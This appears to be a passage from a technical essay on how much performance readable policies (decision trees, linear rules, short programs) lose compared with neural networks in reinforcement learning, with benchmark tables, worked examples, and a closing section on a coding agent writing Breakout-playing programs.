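VIPER then draws a new sample from the records, with each situation's chance of selection proportional to its weight, and fits an ordinary tree to the sample. The second situation appears about 30 times as often as the first, so more of the tree's tests go toward choosing the right action there. The weighting is crude because a situation with two good actions and one disastrous one gets a high weight even if the tree confuses only the two good actions.

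On the video game Pong, the weighting made the trees much smaller. The teacher played from the screen, while the trees received a few numbers about the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both tests and leaves as nodes:

| Score in Pong (21 is perfect) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
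| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The tree with a perfect score has 769 nodes, so there is no representation gap at that size. DAgger needed ten times as many nodes for the same score, so its smaller trees fell short because of a search gap. But a tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests, which is a lot to read. Accepting a score of 20 reduces the number of tests to 63.

On cart-pole, a tree with a single test got a perfect score over runs of 200 steps. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its teacher. This shows that a very large tree can come close to its teacher's score on this task, but not how much capability would be lost with a tree small enough for a person to read.

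Bastani and colleagues had reason to expect copying to work, because earlier research suggested that deep networks outperform simpler models by being easier to train, even when the simpler models could represent equally good solutions. If that holds for control, much of the loss from using trees comes from failing to find good trees that exist. VIPER doesn't completely solve this problem, since Vos and Verwer found that the trees it copied could be worse than the best trees of the same size.

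### Training without a teacher

Vos and Verwer and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) both point out that a small tree may be unable to copy a complex teacher. Training the tree directly avoids this problem, but trees are hard to train by trial and error. A network is trained through many small adjustments to its weights, each of which slightly changes its behavior. Most small adjustments to a test such as "tilt above 0.1" leave its answer unchanged, until one suddenly flips it.

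Early methods grew a tree during training or refitted one from scratch as the policy improved. Bastani and colleagues tried a refitting method on cart-pole, and after 200,000 runs it scored 104 out of 200. A tree with one test can score 200, so the method fell short because it failed to find a good tree, not because trees can't represent a good policy.

Silva and colleagues used soft tests, which send each case partly down both branches. The proportions change smoothly with a weighted sum of the inputs, so the tree can be trained by small adjustments. After training, they kept only the most heavily weighted input in each test and made the split sharp. This lowered the score from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole and from 98 to -88 on the lander, where a neural network scored 88. They didn't train the sharp tree further, so -88 is a poor guide to what small trees can do. A 32-leaf tree by Ringer and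 Tokic averaged 206 on the adjustable-throttle lander, which suggests that most of the drop came from how the sharp tree was found.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* adds yes-or-no tests to the task itself. At each step, a network either applies a test to one input or acts, and its tests and actions together form a tree. In 2018 Verma and colleagues searched for short programs that imitate a network, though Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole. In 2022 Qiu and Zhu trained programs without a network to imitate, and in 2025 Marton and colleagues optimized trees directly.

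Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, in effect train one points score per action. Each action has a list of if-then rules, each rule adds or subtracts points when it applies, and the policy takes the action with the most points. An invented example for the lander:

```
fire main engine:  +40 if falling faster than 0.3;  +15 if height is below 0.5
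do nothing:        +25 if falling slower than 0.1;  +30 if both legs touch the ground
```

Yang and colleagues train policies made of weighted rules. During training, their method repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight and adds a more useful one. In one example, at a height of 0.3 and a falling speed of 0.4, firing the main engine gets 55 points and doing nothing gets 0. They report that these policies matched or outperformed three standard kinds of deep reinforcement learning on seven classic tasks. This limits how much capability the readable form could lose on those tasks, but the tasks are easy, and other readable policies also do well on them.

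### Linear policies for simulated robots

In the MuJoCo physics simulator, a controller reads the positions and speeds of a simulated robot's joints and sets the force of each motor many times a second. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) asked whether controlling these robots requires a neural network. They used linear policies, which set each motor's force to a weighted sum of the inputs.

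The training program adjusts the weights by trial and error. It makes a small random change to all the weights, runs the policy once with the change added and once with it subtracted, and compares the returns. After doing this for several random changes, it moves the weights toward the versions that did better, and moves them further where the difference in returns was larger. Standardizing the inputs mattered, as it does for unit weights, and without it the method failed on the hardest robot, Humanoid.

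With it, the linear policies for Humanoid averaged a return of over 11,500, the highest reported at the time. They also did as well as the best published methods on the other robots, and training took at most a fifteenth as much computing as the fastest competing method. So in 2018 there was no sign that linear policies scored lower than networks on these tasks. However, the best possible return is unknown, and later networks have scored higher on some of the robots.

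Training sometimes failed to find a good policy even when the policy's form allowed one. Mania and colleagues trained policies on the Humanoid task 100 times, using different random seeds. Half of the runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes, but others took much longer, and some never produced a good policy. Every run used the same form of policy, so these differences were search gaps.

The result has two limitations. Humanoid has 376 inputs and 17 motors, so its linear policy has 6,392 weights, which few people would call readable, though HalfCheetah's has only 102. Recht also wrote in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. Linear policies may therefore come close to networks in the simulator but fall further behind on a real robot.

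### A theorem about mazes

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that requiring a policy to be a decision tree does not reduce performance on one kind of task. In this task, an agent moves one step at a time through a *d*-dimensional space, around *k* rectangular obstacles whose sides line up with the axes. They show that some decision tree always takes a shortest path to the goal, and that its depth, the largest number of tests it needs for a decision, is at most a constant multiple of log *k* + 2^*d*.

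The idea is easiest to see in two dimensions. If we extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal, the lines divide the maze into rectangular cells, each either completely blocked or completely free. Inside a free cell, going three steps right and two steps up takes five steps in any order, so we can reroute any shortest path through the corners of the cells without making it longer. We then only need to consider a finite list of corners instead of infinitely many positions, and a standard algorithm can compute the distance from each corner to the goal.

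The tree first finds the agent's cell. It asks whether the agent is left or right of the middle vertical line, then halves the remaining range again and again, and does the same for the horizontal lines. This is where log *k* comes from. It then compares the corners of the cell:

```
corner A:  2 steps away + 9 steps from there to the goal = 11
corner B:  3 steps away + 6 steps from there to the goal =  9    go to B
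```

A cell has four corners in two dimensions and 2^*d* in *d* dimensions, which explains the second term. With ten dimensions, there would be up to 1,024 corners to compare.

The proof also covers moves that fail at random, as long as the chance of failure is the same everywhere. If one move in five fails, every path takes 1.25 times as long on average, so the shortest path is still the shortest. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of randomness or for tasks other than mazes.

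The trees in the theorem have a linear test at each node, and Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure such trees are readable. A test that adds up many inputs with arbitrary weights can be as hard to interpret as a unit in a neural network. But in a two-dimensional maze, the tests are easy to interpret. Most compare one coordinate with a fixed value, and the others determine which of two corners gives the shorter route.

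Size is the more serious problem. With 100 obstacles, there are 201 lines in each direction and about 40,800 cells, and the tree has tens of thousands of leaves. Anyone can follow a single decision, which takes about 20 tests, but hardly anyone could read the whole policy. The tests also contain distances from corners to the goal that a reader can't confirm without solving the maze again.

For trees of this size, the theorem shows that the representation gap is zero. It also gives an algorithm that builds the tree, so there is no search gap either. The theorem doesn't show how much capability a tree with 30 leaves would lose. Mansour and colleagues write that good readable policies may exist for harder tasks, such as chess, Go and video games, without anyone having found them.

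### Forty thousand copied policies

Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of copied policies. They took trained networks from a public collection and copied them with behavior cloning, DAgger and a version of DAgger that uses VIPER's weights. The students were of 15 kinds: linear policies, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of tree with linear tests, and four sizes of small neural network. This produced about 40,000 policies:

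| Tasks | Number of tasks | Copied policies | Compared with the teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control, such as cart-pole and the lander | 8 | 35,000 | almost always as good |
| MuJoCo robots | 4 | 5,000 | worse on average |
| Atari video games | 4 | 400 | worse on average |

The Atari students received lists of objects and their positions, so they didn't have to interpret pixels.

To measure readability without human volunteers, Kohler and colleagues used two proxies. The time a policy takes to choose an action approximates the effort of following one decision, and the size of its program in bytes approximates the effort of reading all of it. They first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python without loops or operations on whole arrays. Without this step, policies of the same kind scored nearly the same on readability even when their sizes were very different, because a single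 line such as "multiply by this matrix" can involve thousands of numbers.

The two proxies for readability, decision time and program size, rank policies differently. Trees were more readable than neural networks by decision time, but by program size a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No form was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best combination of return and readability on the lander, and a tree did on Pong. *ReShap* also finds that the best form varies. Among its copies of one lander network, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the return and a tree kept 81.8%. A linear form therefore has almost no representation gap relative to that network, but the tree's loss could come from either gap. On the Atari game RoadRunner, trees reached 98.9% of one network's return and 102.7% of another's.

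The number of inputs seemed to matter a great deal. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions.

A task counted as "solved" when a policy passed a threshold score, and some thresholds were low. Pong required 14 of 21 points. HalfCheetah required a return of 3,000, about a third of the 8,898 that Ringer and Tokic's network scored, so a policy could solve it and still score far below the best networks.

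The 15 kinds of student that failed on Seaquest included small neural networks, which also weakens the evidence against readable policies. All the students were small and trained by copying, so either could be the cause. Larger trees or direct training might succeed. The result therefore doesn't separate the two gaps, or the effect of a readable form from the effect of small size.

Kohler and colleagues also tried to find out which features of a task predict how readable its policies are. They trained a random forest to predict the two proxies and measured how much it relied on each feature:

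| Feature of the task | Share for decision time | Share for program size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 81% | 36% |
| Length of the teacher's runs | 11% | 9% |
| Teacher's return | 2% | 17% |

The forest predicted how slow and how long the policies were, not how much return they lost. These figures are therefore not shares of the lost performance, and the 11% is not evidence that a long horizon has little effect on that loss.

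Part of the link with the number of inputs is also arithmetic, because a linear policy needs more numbers when it has more inputs. It needs nine for Mountain Car, which has two inputs and three actions, and 3,258 for Seaquest. There were only 16 tasks, and those with the most inputs were all Atari games, so the link may partly reflect other things those games have in common.

### Pruning large trees

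Ringer and Tokic begin with a large tree and prune it. Their best method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. It then runs the smaller tree to measure its return, because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. Each round may lower the return a little, as long as the total loss stays within a fixed limit. If removing a batch lowers the return too much, the method splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it finds the nodes the policy needs.

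On cart-pole, the method pruned the tree to six leaves without lowering performance. On most tasks, the return fell slowly as the tree shrank, then sharply once it was below a certain size. Pruning sometimes raised the return, as on Acrobot, where the controller swings up a two-part pendulum.

Before any pruning, the trees already did much worse than the networks on two of the robots:

| Task | Network's return | Return of a tree with at most 1,024 leaves |
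|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | -101 | -102 |
| Acrobot | -84 | -86 |
| Swimmer, a robot | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah, a robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d, a robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In the first four rows, any representation gap relative to these networks can only be small. Ringer and Tokic think that the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused the losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which would make them representation gaps. Imperfect copying could also have caused them, and the table isn't enough to tell which. The Walker2d tree's returns varied by about 1,061 from run to run, compared with 401 for the network, so it probably walked well in some runs and fell over in others.

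Results on HalfCheetah show how much a measured loss depends on the network used for comparison. The tree that Bastani and colleagues trained in 2018 kept 96% of its teacher's return. Ringer and Tokic's newer tree kept 56%, yet it scored about 1,000 points more with roughly a fifth as many leaves. The simulation versions may differ, but on these figures the networks improved much more than the trees did.

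*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained a soft tree directly to decide when to repair parts of a bridge. The tree's average cost was 1,577, compared with 1,541 for a neural network, a difference of 2.4%. After pruning, the tree had only one test and two leaves, and its performance was comparable. The representation gap relative to the network must therefore be small on this task even for a tree with one test, although that test uses a weighted sum of several inputs. An agency can also add its own rule to such a tree, such as repairing a part whenever more than 10% of it is in the worst condition.

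### Programs that schedule factory work

In job-shop scheduling, every job needs several machines in a fixed order, each machine handles one job at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. The programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* switch between five such rules as conditions change, using at most four levels of if-tests.

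The training method has no teacher. It makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the weights in each new version by testing them on the task, and keeps the best program. The results below give the extra time that each method's schedules took, compared with the best known schedules:

| Jobs and machines | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | Program choosing rules | Best neural scheduler | General solver, one hour |
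|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 and 20 | 16.6% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 and 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% |

The programs did much better than a network trained to choose among the same five rules. *Scheduling That Speaks* attributes this to the reward, which arrives only when the last job is finished, so the network gets little guidance about its earlier choices. The comparison therefore shows that the network was badly trained, and is weak evidence about the limits of programs or networks. The neural schedulers in the fifth column, which choose jobs directly or improve whole schedules, did better than the programs on the smallest problems and slightly worse on the largest.

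If the best known schedules are close to optimal, the two gaps together came to about 13.6% for the programs on the smallest problems after 100 training runs, and about 9.1% after 10,000. The permitted form was the same in both cases, so the search gap after 100 runs was at least 4.5 percentage points. It is unknown how much of the remaining 9.1% comes from the limits of the form.

The method also trained a new program for each scheduling problem and tested it on that same problem, an advantage that a factory might not have. Some of the neural schedulers, by contrast, can handle new problems without retraining. The scores therefore show how well a short program can fit one known set of jobs, but not how well it would handle a new set. A factory that used the method this way would have to check a new program for every new set of jobs.

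## Why a sequence of decisions differs from a single prediction

On noisy tabular data, a small readable model usually performs almost as well as the best complex one. In control tasks, the gap varies much more. A tree with a single test can balance a pole perfectly, but on a simulated walking robot, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves achieved less than half of a network's return. Some features of sequential decisions could explain such large losses, though others make errors matter less than they do in prediction.

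### How errors build up

If a model misjudges 1% of patients, it makes one error in 100 patients on average, and that error does nothing to the other 99. Now suppose that a policy takes a wrong action at 1% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The damage in the other 63% of runs depends on whether the policy can recover:

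| Steps in the run | Runs with no error | Average steps lost if each error costs one step | Average steps lost if the first error ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 | 901 |

A run that is ten times as long loses ten times as many steps if the policy recovers from each mistake at once. If the policy never recovers, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of lost steps by about 70.

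Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage for a policy that copies a teacher. Let *T* be the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the copy chooses a different action from the teacher in situations that the teacher reaches. Then:

```
copy's total cost  ≤  teacher's total cost + T² × ε
```

The copy can first depart from the teacher at any of *T* steps, with a chance of about ε at each. After departing, it may face situations unlike any in its training data, and it can lose up to 1 at every remaining step, for a total loss of at most *T*.

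On some tasks, the number of extra errors does grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program gives a series of yes-or-no answers and uses each answer to work out the next. One error makes every later answer wrong until a second error makes them right again. With an error rate of 1% per step, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 wrong answers in a series of 100.

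The bound describes the worst case and is often uninformative about a typical one. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, it allows an extra loss of 100, which is the most any policy could lose in 100 steps.

DAgger, which also trains the copy on situations that the copy itself reaches, has a milder bound:

```
copy's total cost  ≤  teacher's total cost + u × T × ε
```

Here ε is the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can always recover with an added loss of 3, the bound for the example is 3 instead of 100. If one wrong action can wreck the craft, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

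Neither bound depends on readability, and a network that copies another network can have the same problem, but the form of the copy affects how low ε can go. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the copies has an error rate close to the lowest that any single policy of its form could reach on the situations collected. For a large network, that may be near zero. If no tree of the permitted size can match the teacher in more than 95% of those situations, the tree's error rate will stay around 5% however long training lasts. Over a long sequence of decisions, even a small limitation of the form can then cause a large loss of return.

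Foster and colleagues narrowed the claim about copying in 2024 by counting the runs in which a copy departs from its teacher, instead of the individual steps. If a copy matches its teacher at every step of 1,000 recorded runs, it will probably match the teacher throughout nearly all new runs too, however long they are, unless the training method had an enormous range of policies to choose from. A run in which the copy departs can lose no more than the whole return. So when every step carries a reward, the loss from plain copying grows in proportion to the horizon, not its square. When the total return has a fixed range, the loss need not grow with the horizon.

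But the result assumes that the copy's form can express the teacher's policy exactly. This is true when a network copies a similar network but usually false when a 32-leaf tree copies a network, so the result is less reassuring for policies simple enough for people to read.

All these bounds apply to policies trained to copy a teacher. A policy trained directly to maximize return has no teacher to deviate from, and its return already includes the later effects of each mistake.

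### Agreement with the network and return

In a prediction task, a copy's accuracy can differ from the original's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. If a small tree gives the same answer as a network for 95% of patients, its accuracy is within five percentage points of the network's. In a sequence of decisions, the difference in return has no such simple limit, because a single disagreement can change everything that follows.

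In *ReShap*, copies of each network learned from records of the situations the network reached and the actions it took. For one lander network, the tree chose the network's action in 78.0% of situations and earned 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression chose the network's action less often, in 73.0% of situations, but earned 198.4% of its return.

That network came from DQN, a common method of deep reinforcement learning. The study also copied lander networks from two other common methods, PPO and A2C:

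| Method that trained the network | Tree's share of its return | Logistic regression's share | Linear regression's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | -258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | -598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | -1,471.0% |

A copy that nearly doubles its teacher's return must have had a poor teacher, and some of its disagreements were probably improvements. The DQN row is therefore weak evidence about how much capability a readable form loses, though it is good evidence that agreement is a poor guide to return. In two Atari games, the A2C network repeated one action from start to finish. A tree with a single leaf matched it perfectly, but that agreement doesn't measure how well either of them played.

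The trees may have low returns because they learned to copy the networks only from situations the networks reached, which is the setting of Ross and Bagnell's harsher bound. A tight size limit is probably not the cause. Although *ReShap* prints trees with three levels, its scores are for the full, unpruned trees.

Linear regression failed for a different reason. The lander's actions are numbered 0 for no engine, 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine and 3 for the right engine. Linear regression computes one number and rounds it to the nearest action. When the records are evenly split between the left and right engines, it predicts 2 and fires the main engine. *ReShap* attributes the collapse to errors that add up over the run until the lander crashes. Logistic regression also uses weighted sums of the same eight inputs, but it has a separate sum for each action. It avoided the failure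 and is just as readable, so the damage here came from a poor choice of linear form.

### One leaf for several situations

A small decision tree has few leaves, so each leaf must assign one action to many different situations. In a control task, the wrong action can send the policy back to a situation it has already left, and the policy may never reach its goal.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, studied how this affects training on a grid of four cells:

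```
upper left     upper right
lower left     goal
```

A policy moves up, down, left or right, and earns a reward for each move it makes once it is in the goal. One test is enough for the best possible policy:

```
if in the left column: go right
otherwise:             go down
```

This tree takes a shortest path from every cell, so the representation gap is zero.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* trains such a tree directly by having each step either apply a test or make a move. The policy must choose its next step from the test results alone. If it could see its cell, it would have no reason to apply tests, and the result would not be a tree. Direct training is therefore a problem with hidden information. Before the first test, all four cells look the same to the policy, so it must take the same step in all of them.

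Q-learning, the simplest of the training methods they tried, keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. When a policy can see its situation, some policy is best from every starting point at once, so improving one estimate doesn't conflict with improving another. Hidden information removes this guarantee. Suppose that a move in the goal earns 1 point, a test earns 0.5, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. The test has to earn something, or it would only postpone the next reward. The total values are then:

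| Starting cell | Always go down | Best one-test tree |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 73 |
| Lower left | 0 | 74 |
| Upper right | 99 | 74 |
| Goal | 100 | 75 |
| Average | 50 | 74 |

Always going down is better from the right column because it uses no steps for testing, but it never reaches the goal from the left column. Before testing, the policy has no information about which column it is in. Its estimate for "go down" is an average over the cells, weighted by how often it visits each one. Those frequencies change with the policy, so the estimate keeps shifting during training.

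Q-learning found the best one-test tree in about 3% of runs. When it could see the cell and was free to learn any policy, it found an optimal one in 50% of runs. That is still low for a four-cell grid, probably because Kohler and colleagues counted runs with a wide range of training settings, including bad ones. Across different rewards for testing, the methods most often produced a tree with no test, which repeats the same move forever. Variants that used the true cell during training to improve their estimates, but not to choose actions, found the best tree more often, though still not reliably.

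The difficulty disappeared when the task became classification. The policy had to give each of four cells the right label, and the next cell came up at random whatever the policy did, so the mix of cells behind each estimate stayed fixed. Q-learning then consistently found the best tree. This is the most direct evidence that the sequence itself causes the difficulty, because both experiments used the same training methods and kind of tree. However, the grid is tiny, so the experiment doesn't show how much return direct training loses on larger tasks.

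Copying can also miss the best tree. In the goal, every move earns the same reward, so a perfect teacher may happen to go left there. This teacher uses three different moves, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. Consider a teacher that starts in the upper left and makes 100 moves: right, down, and then left 98 times. Two trees compare with it as follows:

```

same move as teacher    reaches the goal
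left column: right; otherwise: left        99 of 100                no
left column: right; otherwise: down         2 of 100                yes
```

The tree that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time goes back and forth between the two upper cells forever, while the tree that agrees 2% of the time is the best possible policy. Kohler and colleagues found that imitating teachers like this one often failed to produce the best tree, but VIPER almost always found it when the teacher chose at random among equally good moves.

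All these failures are search gaps, because the best tree has only one test and training did not find it. A failed attempt to train a small tree is therefore weak evidence that small trees can't do the task. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers copy networks or fix the shape of the tree in advance, rather than try to overcome the hidden-information problem.

### Why control can be forgiving

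The same feedback that lets errors build up can also remove them. After a slightly wrong action, the policy sees the new situation and can correct for it. Suppose that a controller should remove half of a craft's tilt at each step, starting from 10 degrees:

```
share of the tilt removed       tilt after each step, in degrees
 50%                            5.0     2.5     1.3     0.6
 40%                            6.0     3.6     2.2     1.3
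210%                          -11.0    12.1   -13.3    14.6
-10% (wrong sign)              11.0    12.1    13.3    14.6
```

In this example, any share between 0 and 200% eventually levels the craft, so the exact weight hardly matters within that range. A weight with the wrong sign fails, as it would in a unit-weight score. A weight that is far too large also fails, although it would do no harm in a ranking of patients. Real craft respond with delays, which narrows the safe range.

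Many situations also have more than one good action. From the upper left of the grid, right and down are equally good, and in the goal any move will do. High above the landing pad, firing an engine a few steps early or late makes little difference. The logistic regression copy of the lander network agreed with it 73% of the time and still outscored it. An eight-second landing has 400 steps, so a copy with that rate of agreement would have almost no chance of landing if every disagreement were a serious error.

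In Tetris, players stack falling pieces on a grid ten squares wide, and every full row disappears. The game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Most programs score each possible placement with a weighted sum of a few features and choose the highest. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, give a rule that Pierre Dellacherie, who described himself as an average player, tuned by hand:

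```
score = - 4 × holes - wells - row changes - column changes - landing height + eroded cells
```

Holes are empty squares with full ones above them, wells are narrow gaps between columns, and changes are the number of times full and empty squares alternate along rows and columns. The rule gives credit for eroded cells, which are squares of the new piece that disappear in completed rows. Every weight has size 1 except the 4 for holes. The rule cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game and was the best Tetris program until 2008.

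Later programs with tuned weights and two more features cleared 35 million lines. The comparison is unfair to Dellacherie's rule because it played a version of the game that ends sooner. One of the later programs arrived at weights very close to Dellacherie's.

The size of the difference also depends on the horizon. The hand-made rule achieves only 2% of the tuned program's return. If every cleared row carries the same risk of ending the game, that risk is about 1 in 660,000 for the hand-made rule and 1 in 35 million for the tuned program. In games that stop after 1,000 rows, the hand-made rule would survive 99.8% of the time and the tuned program 99.997%. The small difference in risk per row leads to a large difference in return only because the full game lasts so long.

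Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, explain why a crude rule does so well. In most positions, a player can choose a good placement without knowing the right weights. Some placements are at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one. This is simple dominance, and it settles the comparison for anyone who knows which direction is good for each feature. Cumulative dominance also uses the order of importance. Suppose that holes matter most, then landing height, then row changes, and that fewer or lower is better for all three:

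```
                       holes    landing height    row changes
placement A              1            6               20
placement B              2            5               20
A's advantage           +1           -1                0
running total            1            0                0
```

The running total never falls below zero, so A is at least as good as B for any weights in that order. A third condition, noncompensation, holds when the most important feature on which two placements differ determines which is better, whatever the less important features add up to.

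In Tetris, the falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements. Simple dominance reduces that median to 3, and cumulative dominance reduces it to 1. So in at least half of decisions, a player who knows only the directions and the order of the features has only one placement left to consider. Simple dominance also occurs in backgammon, which requires much more strategy. Dominance is likely to be common wherever the features tend to favor the same option. But even if most decisions are easy, the few hard ones may determine how long a game lasts.

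In *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) used the same regularities to speed up learning. Their method fits a weighted sum but pulls the weights toward each other, so with little data they stay close to unit weights. For each training example, the program simulated the next ten moves seven times for every available placement and recorded the placement that cleared the most rows on average. After three examples, the learned policy cleared an average of more than 1,000 rows on a half-height grid. Other ways of restraining the weights needed considerably more examples to play equally well.

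Each of the three examples could take up to 2,380 simulated moves. The method also started with eight well-chosen features, which people had supplied, as they had in the studies of clinicians and students. It took the features' directions from a program that already played well, and it discarded dominated placements before choosing. Neural networks did badly without such features. According to Algorta and Şimşek, reported attempts by 2019 to learn Tetris from the raw squares had cleared at most a couple of hundred rows.

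A different reward could make the simple rule inadequate. Some versions of Tetris give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once, which requires leaving a deep well open and waiting for the long straight piece, but Dellacherie's rule penalizes wells. Algorta and Şimşek think a weighted sum is probably not the best form of policy for that version.

### Whether simulators have the noise that helps simple models

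According to the Rashomon-set argument, noise helps simple models compete because it makes the differences between models smaller and harder to measure. Simple models usually get less of this help in simulators, which tend to have less noise. In chess and in the four-cell grid, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and many simulated robots also behave predictably once the starting position is set.

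Where a simulator does include chance, researchers can average it out by running a policy again and again. Suppose that two policies truly differ by 10 points and that the returns of each vary by 120 from run to run, about as much as in Ringer and Tokic's lander experiments:

```
uncertainty in the difference, 100 runs each      =  120 × √(2/100)     =  17 points
uncertainty in the difference, 10,000 runs each   =  120 × √(2/10,000)  =  1.7 points
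```

The two policies look equally good after 100 runs, but the better one clearly leads after 10,000. A hospital can't treat the same patient 10,000 times, so it may never detect a difference that small.

Chance can also make control harder for a simple policy. Gusts of wind push a lander into positions it would never reach in calm air, and the policy needs a sensible action for each. Noise in the outcomes of a prediction task doesn't create new kinds of cases.

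The loss from using a readable policy may be smaller in very noisy real control tasks, such as adjusting a patient's treatment over several weeks, than in simulators. Researchers could test this conjecture by adding noise to a simulator in stages and checking whether the network's lead over the best small tree shrinks.

### Features of a task that predict a large loss

The evidence so far suggests some warning signs. Because they come from separate cases rather than a study of how well they predict lost return, they are more useful for deciding where to test carefully than for estimating the loss.

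| Feature of the task | Why it matters | Example | Gap it mainly widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs are not named quantities | A short rule has nothing meaningful to test | Driving from camera images | Representation |
| The right action depends on many inputs in combination | A small tree runs out of tests | Possibly the walking robots | Representation |
| Similar situations need different actions | One leaf has to cover both | The two upper cells, if the tree tests only for the row | Representation |
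| One mistake can ruin the run | Small disagreements cost a great deal | A lander close to the ground | Both |
| The reward requires a plan over many steps | The best action may look bad at first | Tetris with a bonus for four rows | Both |
| The policy's actions determine which situations it sees | Training estimates shift as the policy changes | Direct training on the four-cell grid | Search |
| Chance plays little part | Small improvements are real and add up | Chess | Representation |

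The last two features are common to so many simulated tasks that they are not very informative on their own. A long horizon is not in the table because its effect depends on whether the policy can recover from mistakes. Dellacherie's six-term rule made well over a million placements in an average game, while a lander falling too fast near the ground can crash within a second.

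## Policies written as programs by coding agents

Dellacherie's rule for Tetris was the best of its time, but a person had to invent it and tune it by hand. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (May 2026), Jiayi Weng argues that rules like this lost to neural networks mainly because they took too much work to maintain. Someone adds a rule to fix one failure, and it breaks a case that used to work. They add an exception for that case, and after enough exceptions people are afraid to delete any of the rules.

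A coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results, greatly reduces the effort of writing policies as programs. Weng was maintaining EnvPool, a collection of game environments, and needed a player to test whether the games behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every test took too much compute, so Weng asked OpenAI's agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.4, to write ordinary programs instead. The programs scored far higher than Weng expected. If agents can find such programs for many tasks, much of the apparent performance loss from readable policies came from failing to find good programs.

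### How heuristic learning works

Weng calls the method heuristic learning. The agent improves a policy by rewriting its program after each trial, and nobody trains a network. Weng's first request, for a strategy that solves the Atari game Breakout, produced a mediocre program. A low score alone doesn't reveal whether a program misread the screen, misunderstood the actions or had a bad strategy, so Weng asked the agent to keep up a whole cycle of work:

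1. Try each action and record what changes.
2. Write code that extracts named quantities, such as the ball's position.
3. Write a policy that uses those quantities.
4. Play full games, log the scores and settings, and save videos.
5. Go through the logs and videos to find out how the policy failed.
6. Edit the policy, and rerun old cases to check that they still work.
7. Simplify the code, keep the simpler version if the score holds, and return to step 4.

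One edit can change the whole strategy. Step 2 turns raw data into named facts, a job that people did in the older studies of scoring rules. Steps 6 and 7 are meant to keep exceptions from piling up. They don't always succeed, because the agent may fit the program to tests that are too narrow or add rules until it can no longer manage them.

### Breakout, from 387 to 864 points

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Codex found the positions of the ball and paddle in the game's 128 bytes of memory. Its basic rule predicts where the ball will come down and moves the paddle there. Suppose the ball is at horizontal position 70, 90 pixels above the paddle, and moves 2 pixels right and 4 down at each step:

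```
steps until it lands = 90 / 4         = 22.5
landing point        = 70 + 2 × 22.5  = 115
```

The program also allows for bounces off the side walls. An early version scored 99 points and a later one 387. Three more rules took it to 864:

| New score | What had gone wrong | Rule that the agent added |
|---|---|---|
| 507 | The ball repeated a path that hit no more bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim 12 pixels to one side of the landing point, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side |
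| 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim three steps ahead of such a ball instead of six |
| 864 | Aiming to one side pulled the paddle out of position when few bricks were left | After 432 points, reduce the sideways shift as the ball gets close, and allow for the paddle's delayed response |

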